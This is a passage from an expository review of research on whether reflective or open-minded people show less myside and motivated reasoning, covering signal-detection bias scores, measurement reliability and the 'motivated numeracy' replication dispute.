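Stanovich and Toplak report that scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predict almost every common reasoning error except myside bias, even though some theorists define AOT as a set of habits for avoiding that bias. In one study by Stanovich and Toplak's group, people wrote arguments about several public issues and produced more for their own side. The size of this imbalance did not correlate with AOT, dogmatism or need for cognition.

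Robyn Macpherson and Stanovich measured myside bias in the arguments people wrote and in how they judged evidence. Stanovich and Toplak report that neither measure correlated significantly with AOT or need for cognition, but Marin and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people high in need for cognition judged an experiment with more bias. Hubeny and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, also found no significant link between myside bias and either AOT or the CRT.

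Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. This fits Kahan's theory that skilled thinkers defend their group's position. But the study compared people's opinions about the climate, not their judgments of a piece of evidence, so high scorers might have disagreed more because they had read more, or read different things.

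Baron (2017), in *Comment on Kahan and Corbin*, thought that part of the result was a floor effect, a statistical artefact that can occur when one group's answers are already near the bottom of a scale. If most conservatives reject human-caused warming outright, for example, their answers have little room to vary with AOT. The gap between the parties could then widen only because open-minded liberals are surer than other liberals. Baron also suggested that AOT may mainly affect which side people join, which would make comparisons within each party misleading.

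In 2018, Neil Stenhouse and colleagues looked for Kahan and Corbin's pattern and found no significant widening of the gap, but also no evidence that open-minded people disagreed less. In a follow-up, Stenhouse and April Eichmeier asked people to rate the strength of arguments, and high AOT scorers favoured their own side's arguments as much as low scorers did. The evidence that AOT makes bias worse is therefore weak, while several studies support the claim that it makes no difference.

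Baron suggested that people drop their open-minded standards where they feel strongly committed. This could explain the missing correlation, but Baron did not think it explained the climate result. The 2017 comment disputes the idea that conservatives fail to apply open-minded thinking to global warming.

Marin and colleagues provide some evidence that reflective people are less biased. They asked Finnish participants to rate 50 bad arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated bad arguments for their own side 2.63 on average and bad arguments against it 1.98. The researchers combined the CRT, AOT, scientific reasoning and low trust in intuition into one score. People with high scores were less likely to accept bad arguments for their own side (a correlation of −.39) and only slightly less likely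 to accept those against it (−.11), so their ratings favored their own side less.

There are two reasons for caution. People already rated the opposing arguments so low that high scorers had little room to rate them lower, so a floor effect could account for some of the difference. The pattern also did not hold for AOT on its own. High AOT scorers were stricter with both sides by almost the same amount (standardised weights of −.18 and −.17), which left the gap between the two about as wide. The CRT predicted stricter ratings only of arguments for one's own side. Need for cognition predicted slightly stricter ratings only of arguments against it, as one would expect if people who enjoy thinking use it to defend their views.

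In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak gave the 13-item actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scale to about 680 people. Higher scorers tended to be more liberal, with a correlation of .356. The study also asked about nine disputed claims that appeal to liberals. One was that most living white Americans are descended from slave owners, a large exaggeration that almost half the sample agreed with. Liberals were more likely to agree with each of the nine claims, but high AOT scorers were not significantly more likely to agree with any of them and were significantly less likely to agree with five.

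Stanovich and Toplak conclude that open-minded people can resist claims that favor their side. The result shows that the scale for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) measures more than liberalism. It is weaker evidence about bias, because a person who doubts all sweeping claims would give the same answers. The researchers also did not include claims that appeal to conservatives.

Stanovich and Toplak concluded in 2023 that researchers have to show people evidence against a belief they actually hold and see what they do, rather than just ask them whether it is good to consider contrary evidence. Another option is the Ideological Turing Test, in which people try to argue for an opposing view well enough to pass as one of its supporters. *The Ideological Turing Test* presents this task as a behavioural measure of open-mindedness.

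### People who approve of biased reasoning

The AOT items are mostly about evidence and changing one's mind. They do not cover whether it is acceptable to believe something because it is comforting or because one's friends believe it. In *Believe What You Will*, a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, Jettinghoff (2025) asked people directly to rate how far four goals should guide beliefs about facts: accuracy, morality, loyalty to a group and feeling good. One item was about whether it is "important for people to believe things that make them feel good".

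Jettinghoff used a statistical method to group people with similar answers and found three groups. "Empiricists" put accuracy well ahead of everything else, "Moralists" approved of accuracy and morality, and "Indiscriminates" approved of all the goals to some extent. In a sample of 1,249 Americans that matched the population on sex, party and education, 20 percent were Empiricists. If that is right, many people do not share the standard psychologists use to call them biased.

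Two experiments tested whether people reason as they say they should. Participants rated how useful either analytic or emotional intelligence is, then took a test of that skill. The researchers told them, falsely, that they had scored 20 percentiles above or below their prediction, and asked them to rate the skill again. After a bad result, someone who wants to feel good about themselves has a reason to decide that the skill is not so useful.

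In the first experiment, with 1,262 people, ratings fell by 0.11 points on a five-point scale after bad news and by 0.02 after good news. In a repeat with 1,264 people, ratings fell by 0.04 after bad news and rose by 0.05 after good news. Both times, only the Indiscriminates showed a significant bias.

This looks like a clear exception to the paradox, since people who disapproved of wishful thinking did not appear to engage in it. But the evidence is thinner than the sample sizes suggest:

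- Empiricists made up only 10 percent of the first sample, or about 126 people, which is too few to rule out a small bias. In the second they made up 35 percent. The groups may therefore not consist of the same sort of people each time.
- In the repeat, the difference between Indiscriminates and Empiricists was barely significant (p = .045), and the difference between Indiscriminates and Moralists was not (p = .083).
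- Participants answered the questions about belief after they had received the false scores and re-rated the skill, so the experience could have affected their answers.

The topic also matters. Few people have a conviction about the usefulness of emotional intelligence, and the exception disappeared when Jettinghoff turned to a moral issue. In two further experiments, 1,185 and 1,247 participants said whether they thought Black Americans are imprisoned more often because of their own choices or because of an unjust system. They then read five weak items, such as the opinions of a pastor and a police officer, and said whether each counted as evidence. Jettinghoff varied which explanation each item supported.

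In the first of these experiments, the odds that people would count an item as evidence were about four times as high for welcome items as for unwelcome ones. In the second, they were about eight times as high. Empiricists were as biased as Moralists and more biased than Indiscriminates, though the difference from Indiscriminates was only marginally significant in the second experiment. Prior beliefs could explain some of the preference for welcome items, because someone who already thinks the system is unjust may have reason to trust an officer who agrees. Jettinghoff argues that prior beliefs cannot justify treating such weak items as evidence at all.

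In the second experiment, the Empiricists approved of moral goals almost as much as accuracy. People's general approval of moral reasoning did not predict how biased they were in either experiment, but a more specific question in the second did. Right after judging the items, people said whether they should have let their moral values influence those judgments, and those who said yes had been more biased.

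## Tasks that give each person a bias score

Researchers can also have each person judge a set of claims or solve a set of puzzles, then calculate a bias score from how far the answers favour one side. If that score is trustworthy, they can check whether it tends to be lower in people who score higher on reflection or open-mindedness.

### What an average hides

Many experiments on motivated reasoning give one group a study with a welcome result and another group the same study with an unwelcome result. If the first group rates its study one point higher on average, everyone may favour welcome results by one point, or half the people may favour them by two points and the other half not at all. Because nobody rated both versions, the researcher can't tell who was biased. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, warns that such comparisons can give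 the false impression that everyone is prone to a bias, and to the same extent.

An average can hide people with the opposite bias. Most people find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?* describes a study by Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder, who looked at individuals and concluded that a minority trust repeated statements less.

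Researchers can still divide each group by CRT score and check whether the average gap is smaller among high scorers. This can show that reflective people are less biased on average, but not whether the same person would be biased again next month or on another issue.

To score individuals, researchers need each person to deal with both sides of an issue. Toplak and Stanovich (2003), in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, asked 112 students to write arguments for and against their own position on three issues, including whether students should pay the full cost of a university education. A student who writes five arguments for their own side and two against it has an imbalance of three. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, people in the United Kingdom evaluated two invented studies, one in which stricter regulations reduced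 CO2 emissions and one in which they increased them. The researchers calculated each person's bias score from only these two evaluations, so the score is crude.

People who see both versions of a problem may remember the first and try to be consistent. Outcome bias, for example, is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. One team of researchers showed people the same decisions twice, a week apart, with different outcomes. To avoid the wait, Berthet used different decisions. For example, one student went to a party two days before an exam and passed, while another got stuck in traffic, walked to the exam as fast as possible and still arrived too late. People can judge both in one sitting, but the decisions differ in more than their outcomes, which adds error to the score.

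### Separating bias from accuracy

In studies of misinformation, people typically read a list of claims and mark each one true or false. The number of false claims a person accepts is a poor measure of bias. A person may accept false claims because they can't tell them from true ones, because they believe most of what they read, or because the claims suit their side.

Researchers separate these possibilities with signal detection theory. It assumes that every claim strikes a person as more or less plausible, that true claims seem more plausible on average, and that the person calls a claim true if its plausibility passes some threshold. A hit is a true claim that the person calls true, and a false alarm is a false claim that the person calls true. Two formulas then describe the person:

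d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. Truth sensitivity, d′, is how much more plausible the person finds true claims than false ones, and it is 0 for someone who is guessing. The acceptance threshold, c, is how plausible a claim must be for the person to accept it. It is negative for someone who accepts claims easily and positive for someone who is hard to convince.

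A biased person requires less of claims that suit them, so researchers calculate c separately for welcome and unwelcome claims and take the difference:

myside bias = c for unwelcome claims − c for welcome claims

Suppose Anna and Ben judge the same long list of claims. Half the claims are true, and for each person, half are welcome.

| | Welcome claims: hits / false alarms | Unwelcome claims: hits / false alarms | d′ | Myside bias |
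|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% / 50% | 50% / 20% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Ben | 66.3% / 33.7% | 66.3% / 33.7% | 0.84 | 0 |

For Anna's welcome claims, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(50%) is 0, so d′ is 0.84 and c is −0.42. For the unwelcome claims, z(50%) is 0 and z(20%) is −0.84, so d′ is also 0.84, but c is +0.42. Anna tells true from false equally well for both kinds of claim, but she is much easier to convince of the welcome ones, and the difference between her two thresholds is 0.84. Ben's z values are 0.42 and −0.42 for both kinds of claim, so d′ is 0.84, both thresholds are 0, and he shows no bias.

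A researcher who ignored which claims were welcome would see little difference between Anna and Ben. Anna marks 65 percent of all the claims correctly and Ben 66.3 percent, while Anna accepts 35 percent of the false claims and Ben 33.7 percent. But about 71 percent of the false claims that Anna accepts are welcome ones, compared with half of Ben's. A campaign to teach people to spot false claims might do little to change that imbalance.

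### How unreliable scores hide connections

A score's reliability is how consistently it ranks the same people. It ranges from 0, where the order is random each time, to 1, where the order is the same every time.

A task can work well in experiments and still be unreliable for scoring individuals. *Are we capturing individual differences?* explains this "reliability paradox", a term from Hedge and colleagues. Experimenters prefer tasks that produce the same effect in nearly everyone. But if nearly everyone has about the same amount of bias, the small differences between their scores are mostly chance, and their ranking will change if they do the task again.

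To correct for the way unreliable scores weaken correlations, researchers can turn round the formula that Meyer and colleagues relied on for the CRT and the maths test:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose that reflection and bias really correlate at −.40, but that the test of each has a reliability of .50. Researchers can expect to observe a correlation of only −.40 × √(.50 × .50) = −.20. They would need about 47 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of −.40, but about 194 for −.20. A small study with poor tests could easily miss the correlation and lead researchers to conclude that reflection makes no difference.

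The correction is only an estimate, and it increases the uncertainty along with the correlation. In a study of 100 people, chance can move a correlation by about .20 in either direction. Correcting for two reliabilities of .50 doubles that margin to about .40.

Measures of bias have often had poor reliability. Berthet describes a score that combined single questions about 15 different biases and had a reliability of .48. Two versions of another test, with 13 questions, had reliabilities of .37 and .23. A bias score with a reliability of .23 can't be expected to correlate above .48 with anything, however strong the real connection. Tests with several questions for each bias were much more reliable, and in one study the scores for six of seven biases had reliabilities above .70. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, reviewed 108 studies that had measured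 41 biases in individuals and concluded that some well-known biases still lack a reliable test.

### Fifteen traits and no reliable link to bias

Hubeny and colleagues, in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, used signal detection to measure people's truth sensitivity, acceptance threshold and myside bias, and compared these with 15 personality and thinking-style traits. In the first study, 141 Democrats and 133 Republicans judged 80 news headlines, 20 for each combination of real or false and pro-Democrat or pro-Republican. In the second, 122 people who favoured covid vaccines and 100 who opposed them judged 80 statements about the vaccines. A percentage of 0 or 100 would make z infinite, so they replaced these with 2.5 and 97.5.

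The bias was substantial in both studies, averaging 0.66 for politics and 0.90 for vaccines, so Anna's 0.84 would be fairly typical. People differed a good deal, with standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.04. These differences were partly systematic, since the scores had reliabilities of .75 and .70, and a person's bias on the odd-numbered claims helped predict which false claims they accepted among the even-numbered ones.

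Reflective and open-minded people were better at telling true claims from false ones. A seven-item Cognitive Reflection Test, with four items that need no maths, measured reflection, and the 13-item Actively Open-minded Thinking scale measured open-mindedness.

| Correlation with | Truth sensitivity: politics | Truth sensitivity: vaccines | Myside bias: politics | Myside bias: vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
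| CRT | .30 | .32 | .11 | −.12 |
| AOT | .28 | .37 | .13 | −.12 |
| Need to belong | −.13 | .12 | −.13 | −.16 |
| Identifying with like-minded people | .00 | −.10 | .00 | .04 |

Neither the CRT nor AOT correlated consistently with myside bias. High scorers on either measure were slightly more biased about politics and slightly less biased about vaccines. Of these four correlations, only the one between AOT and political bias was statistically significant, and it fell to .05 when the researchers controlled for party. People who stop and think seem to know better which claims are true, but they don't seem any more even-handed about claims they are unsure of.

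Traits describing attachment to a group predicted bias no better. The researchers measured identification with like-minded people as how close people felt to those who shared their views minus how close they felt to humanity as a whole, and found it unrelated to bias. People with a strong need to belong were slightly less biased, the opposite of what the researchers expected, but the link was no longer significant after they controlled for party or for vaccine attitudes.

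Hubeny and colleagues predicted that ten of the 15 traits would correlate with myside bias. For example, they expected more of it in neurotic people, who might have more need to protect a comforting belief, and less in people with high self-esteem. None of the ten predictions held in the political study. In the vaccine study, people with a conspiracy mentality (a tendency to explain events by secret plots) were more biased, with a correlation of .26. But this reflected a difference between supporters and opponents of the vaccines, and it disappeared when the researchers controlled for which side a person was on.

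Chance is a better explanation for these results than unreliable scores. For the CRT and vaccine bias, the reliabilities were .76 and .70, so correcting for unreliability only changes the correlation from −.12 to −.16. With 222 people, the true correlation before that correction could plausibly be anywhere from about −.25 to .01. But if reflection generally reduced bias by much, the political study should also have found a negative correlation, and it found a slightly positive one. The average of the two correlations is close to zero, with a margin of about .09 either way. The studies are therefore good evidence against a large general effect, but they could have missed a small one or one that applies only to some topics. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, which applied signal detection to health claims, also reports only small links between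 personal traits and people's readiness to accept claims.

### The direction and the size of a bias

Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, developed another way to score individuals. They started with 30 factual claims about climate and energy or about migration and domestic security, and kept 20. Each claim has a correct answer that suits either the left or the right in German politics. Four of the climate claims show how this works:

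| Claim | Correct answer | The correct answer suits |
|---|---|---|
| Summer ice covered about a third more of the Arctic in 1980 than today | True | The left |
| Germany emits far less CO2 per person than China | False | The left |
| An electric car takes more energy to build than a petrol or diesel car | True | The right |
| Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year | False | The right |

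The bias score, b′, compares how often the person is right on each kind of claim:

b′ = z(percentage correct where the right answer suits the right) − z(percentage correct where it suits the left)

A positive score means a bias towards the right and a negative score a bias towards the left. If Anna is on the left, she accepts 80 percent of the true claims that suit the left and rejects 80 percent of the false claims that suit the right. She is therefore correct on 80 percent of the claims where the correct answer suits the left, but on only 50 percent of those where it suits the right, so b′ is 0 − 0.84 = −0.84. Her score is the same size as before, but negative.

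Stolp and colleagues gave the claims to 446 people in Germany in July 2024 and to another 1,359 that December. In the first sample, people's bias scores on two halves of the claims correlated at .49, which implies a reliability of .65 for all 20 claims, because a longer test is more reliable. This is acceptable for research on groups, but not for telling one person how biased they are. Truth sensitivity had a reliability of only .23 in this test, so its correlations with other measures mean little.

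People's bias scores (b′) for climate and security correlated at .35 in both samples. The paper's summary describes this as moderate coherence and as a sign that biased evaluation does not depend only on the issue. But the scores are signed, so the correlation shows that people lean the same way on both topics, which is to be expected because people on the left about climate tend to be on the left about migration too.

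Whether some people are less biased than others depends on the size of their bias, whatever its direction. When Stolp and colleagues dropped the plus and minus signs in the larger sample, the correlation between the two topics fell to .10. Politics may explain even that, because people who are far to the left on both topics, or far to the right on both, have large scores on both. If the scores follow bell curves centred on zero, a correlation of .35 between the signed scores would by itself produce a correlation of about .11 between their sizes. The result is therefore no evidence of a further tendency to be biased in general.

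It is also weak evidence that no such tendency exists, for two reasons:

- The size scores are probably very noisy. Each topic has only ten claims, and only four of the climate claims have an answer that suits the right. Someone who gets three of those four correct instead of two moves their climate score by 0.67. If the size scores had a reliability of .25, a correlation of .10 would correspond to a true correlation of .40.
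- Zero may not be the score of an unbiased person. In the first sample, people were correct on about 76 percent of the security claims whose answer suits the right, but only 52 percent of those whose answer suits the left. Germans may lean to the right on security, or those claims may just have been easier.

If the security claims that suit the right were easier, they would add perhaps 0.5 to everyone's security score. A left-wing person with a true score of −0.5 would then seem unbiased about security, and a right-wing person with a true score of 0.5 would seem twice as biased as they are. The average climate score was shifted slightly the other way. Left-wing people would look more biased about climate and right-wing people more biased about security, which would lower the correlation between the sizes of people's biases on the two topics. Stolp and colleagues found that people's politics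 predicted which claims they got right, even after allowing for how hard each claim was. This shows that the bias exists, but not what score an unbiased person would get.

The choice of claims also affects what b′ measures. The researchers kept a claim only if people's political position predicted who got it right, and dropped 12 that failed this test or a similar test for political knowledge. This makes sense for detecting ideological bias, but it also removes claims on which left and right do about equally well, so the typical bias is probably smaller than the test suggests.

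Better-informed people were not less biased. The size of the bias correlated at .15 with political knowledge and .01 with education. Stolp and colleagues think this fits the idea that people use what they know to defend their side, but a correlation of .15 is weak evidence for it. They did not give people a CRT or an AOT scale, so their results are only indirect evidence about cognitive style.

They also examined whether people's bias followed their party or their values. Party loyalty, age and sex together explained about 28 percent of the differences in b′. Values such as concern for the environment, respect for tradition and opposition to immigration explained about 45 percent, and adding party loyalty raised this only to 47 percent. Loyalty is easier to separate from conviction in Germany than in the United States because Germany has several parties on each side. The result suggests that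 group membership matters less than what people believe, but some of the values questions, such as whether climate change worries them, were so close to the subject of the claims that they were bound to predict the answers well.

### Whether bias carries over to other issues

The size scores for climate and security correlate at .10, which fits Toplak and Stanovich's view that a person's myside bias on one issue is a weak predictor of their bias on another. Partly for this reason, they call myside bias an outlier among biases in *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022).

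But low correlations between issues are convincing only if the score for each issue is reliable. Hubeny and colleagues got fairly reliable scores, but they tested different people on politics and on vaccines, so they couldn't check whether the same people were biased about both.

Researchers can use puzzles to test confirmation bias, which makes it easier to test the same people in several ways. In *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias*, Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle (2024) gave 200 people nine tasks based on three puzzles. For each puzzle, they tested how people searched for evidence, how they weighed it, and what they remembered of it.

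- In the card puzzle, people test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They see E, C, 4 and 9. Turning over the 9 could disprove the rule, because there might be a vowel behind it, while nothing behind the 4 could.
- The number puzzle is a version of Wason's 2, 4, 6 task. In an item from *confirmation bias 2 4 6 task*, an opponent says that 7, 8, 9 fits a secret rule, and the person suspects that the rule is any three ascending numbers. They say whether they would try 1, 2, 3, which fits their idea, and whether they would try 6, 4, 2, which doesn't. Someone who would try only 1, 2, 3 scores 1, and someone who would try both scores 0.
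- In the interview puzzle, people choose questions to find out whether somebody is emotionally stable. Asking how the person keeps calm under pressure invites evidence of stability, and asking how they show nervousness invites the opposite.

Berthet and colleagues found that scores agreed more when the tasks tested the same mental process in different puzzles than when they tested different processes in the same puzzle. They concluded that a common factor underlies the different measures of confirmation bias, "at least to some extent".

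Teovanović and Berthet (2024), in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Two of the three researchers, the number of people and the design are the same, so the two papers probably analyse the same data. The correlations among the nine scores averaged .22 and ranged from −.10 to .66. A statistical model with three separate but related biases, for searching, weighing and remembering, fitted the scores better than a model with one general bias. Adding a general bias to the three did not significantly improve the fit. Teovanović and Berthet therefore describe confirmation bias as a family of related habits.

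The disagreement is partly about what counts as common. Both papers found that the puzzle mattered less than the process, although the difference looks small in Teovanović and Berthet's table. Scores for the same process in different puzzles correlate at about .30 on average, and scores for different processes in the same puzzle at about .26. The strongest correlation, .66, was between weighing evidence in the card puzzle and in the number puzzle. It rises to about .83 after correction for reliabilities of .93 and .68. Some people seem to undervalue evidence against the idea they are testing in more than one puzzle. This doesn't show that the same people also search for evidence in a one-sided way, and the scores for searching in the three puzzles correlated at only .13 to .30.

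*Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* reports a similar result from another field. People learned what level of pain or mental effort to expect, and they learned more from experiences that matched the cue they had seen than from those that contradicted it. The size of this bias was moderately stable across the pain and effort tasks, which had about 95 people each.

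None of these tasks involves a conviction, since people don't care whether a rule about vowels is true. Someone who tests such a rule badly has misunderstood how to test rules, and may make the same mistake in every puzzle. But if that person has strong opinions about immigration and none about nuclear power, they may favour their own side only on immigration. The puzzle results therefore make it more plausible that people have stable habits in handling evidence, but they do not contradict Toplak and Stanovich, whose theory is about beliefs people care about.

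Researchers still lack a standard test of motivated reasoning itself. A project funded by the John Templeton Foundation aims to build one. According to its summary, behavioural scientists and philosophers have rarely studied personality differences in such reasoning.

### Why a bias score does not reveal a motive

Anna's score shows that she accepts welcome claims more easily than unwelcome ones, but it doesn't show that she wants them to be true. One reason is that honest prior beliefs can produce the same pattern, as with the supporter and the doubter of curfews.

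Signal detection makes it possible to work out how strong those beliefs would need to be. A person who only wants to be right should set a lower threshold for claims from a pile that they expect to be mostly true. The best threshold is

c = ln(expected false claims / expected true claims) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a d′ of 0.84, a threshold of −0.42 is the best one for somebody who expects about 59 percent of the claims in the pile to be true. The best threshold for somebody who expects only 41 percent to be true is +0.42. Anna could therefore get a bias score of 0.84 just by expecting her own side to be right 59 percent of the time and the other side 41 percent of the time, with no wish involved. In the studies, half of the claims on each side were true, so this expectation would have been mistaken. But the expectation is a mild one, and someone could easily form it from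 ordinary experience.

People may also know different facts. A German who reads a lot about melting ice will know that the Arctic claim is true, but may never have read how much energy it takes to build an electric car. They would be right more often on the claims that suit the left, and this would show up as bias in b′. They may have chosen one-sided reading, but they may also have read what their friends or school gave them.

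Partisans may instead be cheering for their side, marking an awkward claim false to make a point while suspecting it is true. When Stolp and colleagues removed the fastest 10 percent of people from their data, the scores were almost identical, which suggests that careless answers were not the cause. But deliberate cheering takes no less time than honest answering, so this check doesn't rule it out, and they acknowledge that it remains plausible.

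Stolp and colleagues say that their test measures behaviour and can't identify the mechanism behind it. They suggest adding response times, confidence ratings, or rewards for accuracy. Rewarding correct answers should reduce bias in people who are cheering for their side, but have little effect on people who honestly expect the other side's claims to be false. People who reason towards a conclusion they want without noticing it might respond in either way.

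## Experiments that reverse the result of the same data table

A bias score compares a person's answers to different claims, so a difference in how easy or familiar the claims are can look like bias. Researchers can avoid this with an outcome-switching experiment, which randomly shows each participant one of two versions of the same study. The method and numbers are identical, but the result suits the left in one version and the right in the other. If each side still judges the study more favorably, or reads it more accurately, when the result suits that side, the quality of the study can't be the reason.

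### A table that misleads at a glance

The best-known experiment of this kind uses a table that has a correct reading. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, told participants that a city government was deciding whether to ban people from carrying concealed handguns in public. Researchers had supposedly compared cities with and without such a ban, and counted how many saw crime rise or fall over the next year. Here is one version of the invented results, with a last column that the participants did not see:

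| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75 / 298 = 25% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 21 / 128 = 16% |

Participants had to say whether crime was more likely to decrease or to increase in cities with a ban than in cities without one. Most people take a shortcut. They may notice that crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in only 75, which ignores the cities without a ban. Or they may notice that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and only 107 without, which ignores that the study had more than twice as many cities with a ban. Either shortcut leads to the conclusion that the ban increased crime. The correct answer is that cities with a ban were more likely to have a decrease, because crime fell in 25 percent of them and in 16 percent of those without.

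Kahan and colleagues reversed the result by swapping the two column headings and leaving the numbers alone. Crime now fell in 223 of the cities with a ban, so people who use a shortcut would conclude that the ban works, but the correct answer is that the ban was associated with more crime. Two other versions used the same numbers for a skin cream that might make a rash better or worse, a question on which neither party has a position. Each participant saw one of the four tables. Random guesses would be right half the time, so people who use a shortcut do worse than chance.

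Participants only had to say which way the results pointed. By an ordinary significance test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly 5 percent of the time, so a careful reader could answer correctly without being persuaded that bans reduce crime. Someone who thought the question was about real cities might answer from prior belief and so seem to have misread the table.

The experiment needs people from both parties. Kahan and colleagues estimated that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer was that crime rose under the ban. They suggest that many people of all political views expected a gun ban to fail. Testing only conservatives would have made this expectation look like partisan bias, while testing only liberals would have hidden some of that bias. Averaging the two sides cancels the effect,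 because the expectation helps conservatives with the table whose result they welcome and liberals with the one whose result they don't.

### Judging the reflection test by who does well on it

In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) had already tried reversing the reported result on a question without a correct answer. He gave 1,750 American adults the three-question CRT, then asked them to rate, on a six-point scale, how much they agreed that the test is good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. Some had read only that psychologists believe it is. Others had also read either that people who accept the evidence for climate change tend to score better, or that people who reject it do.

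| What participants read | Average rating, left | Average rating, right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who scores better | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| People who accept climate change score better | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| People who reject climate change score better | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Each side thought better of the test when told that its own side did well on it, and the two sides were about equally biased. But the experiment only partly supported Kahan's theory that reflective people are more biased. Among people who read that climate sceptics score better, those who had solved none of the problems hardly differed by party in how likely they were to accept the test. The gap between the parties was 28 points wider (margin of error 19 points) among those who had solved two. Among people who read that sceptics score worse, the parties disagreed strongly even among low scorers, and the gap was only 8 points wider among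 high scorers, which could easily be chance.

Kahan suggested that the gap was wider because reflective people are quicker to notice what the evidence implies about their group. Yet the least reflective participants also noticed it when they read that sceptics score worse. The CRT was also very hard for this sample, with only 13 percent solving the bat and ball problem. About a fifth solved two or more of the three problems, so the result depends on some 350 people divided among three groups. A liberal who already thinks climate sceptics are closed-minded also has some reason to doubt a test on which sceptics do well, so it is hard to say how much of the gap was a mistake.

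### Motivated numeracy

The table experiment has a correct answer, which removes some of this difficulty. Kahan and colleagues ran it with 1,111 American adults, who also answered nine numeracy questions, including the three CRT problems. Overall, 59 percent misread their table.

For the skin cream, numerate people did better, and politics made no difference. Even so, only the top tenth, who had at least seven numeracy questions right, reached 75 percent correct. For the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer was politically welcome. Kahan and colleagues estimated how much more often someone with seven numeracy questions right would read the table correctly than someone of the same politics with three right:

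| | Correct answer is welcome | Correct answer is unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points | 11 points |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points | 3 points |

The two figures for unwelcome answers are within the margin of error, which was 16 to 20 points for all four.

The partisan gap in this experiment is the difference in accuracy between people whose politics the correct answer suited and people whose politics it did not. The gap was 25 points among people who answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points among those who answered seven. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points, with 20 as the estimate. Kahan and colleagues called this pattern "motivated numeracy", and it became the main evidence for the theory of motivated System 2 reasoning.

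Numerate partisans read unwelcome tables about as badly as other partisans did. Their accuracy differed more between welcome and unwelcome tables because they were much better at reading the welcome ones. This is a good reason to doubt that participants simply ticked their party's answer, since the less numerate would then have done just as well on the welcome tables.

There is also little evidence about highly numerate people. If about a tenth of the sample answered seven or more questions correctly, only about 55 of those people read a gun table, and they were split further by table and by party. The 45-point gap comes from a statistical model that Kahan and colleagues fitted to the whole sample, which can be wrong at the extremes.

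### Replications and the dispute about them

In 2017, Ballarini and Sloman reported in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* that they found motivated reasoning in general but "failed to replicate" the effect of numeracy. They tested 55 people, few of them conservative. Kahan objected that a sample so small, with so little variety in politics and numeracy, could not test the original result, and that casual readers would accept the abstract's claim. Ballarini and Sloman at first agreed that they should have described the work differently. Sloman then decided to stand by the wording, pointing out that each of their participants had done more tasks than Kahan's had. *Failure of failure to replicate*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces the emails. Gelman thought Kahan was right.

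A reader's comment under the post describes a researcher who tests 60 people and gets a significant result (*p* = .03). Another repeats the study with 20 people, gets *p* = .25, and announces a failure to replicate. The two effects are almost the same size, about 0.57 standard deviations, but the second study was too small to detect it. The same reasoning applies to the tables. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so if 1,111 people give a margin of 16 points, 55 people reading one table each would give a margin of about 70. Extra tables per person would reduce this somewhat, but the study could hardly have detected a 20-point widening.

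Larger studies followed, and researchers disagree about how to count them. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four successful replications:

- Kahan and Peters repeated the original experiment with 1,596 people.
- Washburn and Skitka tested 1,347 people on issues that included gun control, health care, nuclear power and same-sex marriage.
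- Khanna and Sood ran three studies about gun laws.
- Nurse and Grant gave 504 Australians a table about climate change.

By contrast, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, whose own experiment came three years later, credit only one independent team with a replication: Nurse and Grant.

Some of the confusion arises because researchers use "motivated numeracy" for two findings. The first is that people read a table better when its result suits them. The second is that this gap grows with numeracy, and only this finding supports Kahan's theory. Connor and colleagues say they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, but they found only the first. They gave 746 people, mostly British, a table about whether a stricter entry policy reduced radicalisation among immigrants. People's politics affected how well they read it (*p* = .03 on one measure of politics and .04 on another), but numeracy did not significantly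 change this effect (*p* = .72 and .87).

Connor and colleagues' study is fairly weak evidence against Kahan's theory. They planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money. Their participants averaged 5.4 out of 7 on a numeracy test with questions such as what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place, so the test probably did little to separate good reasoners from very good ones. Everyone also spent ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, which might have affected their answers.

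The same split appears in Sweden, where Lind and colleagues tested people on a table about immigration and crime. Participants with a national outlook and those with a global outlook each did better on the version that suited them, but Stagnaro and colleagues list the study among those that failed to find the effect of numeracy. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, was the largest attempt, with 3,000 participants and an analysis plan published in advance. It found no general tendency for politics to matter more among numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues class its results as mixed, so it does not settle the question.

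### When the gap itself disappears

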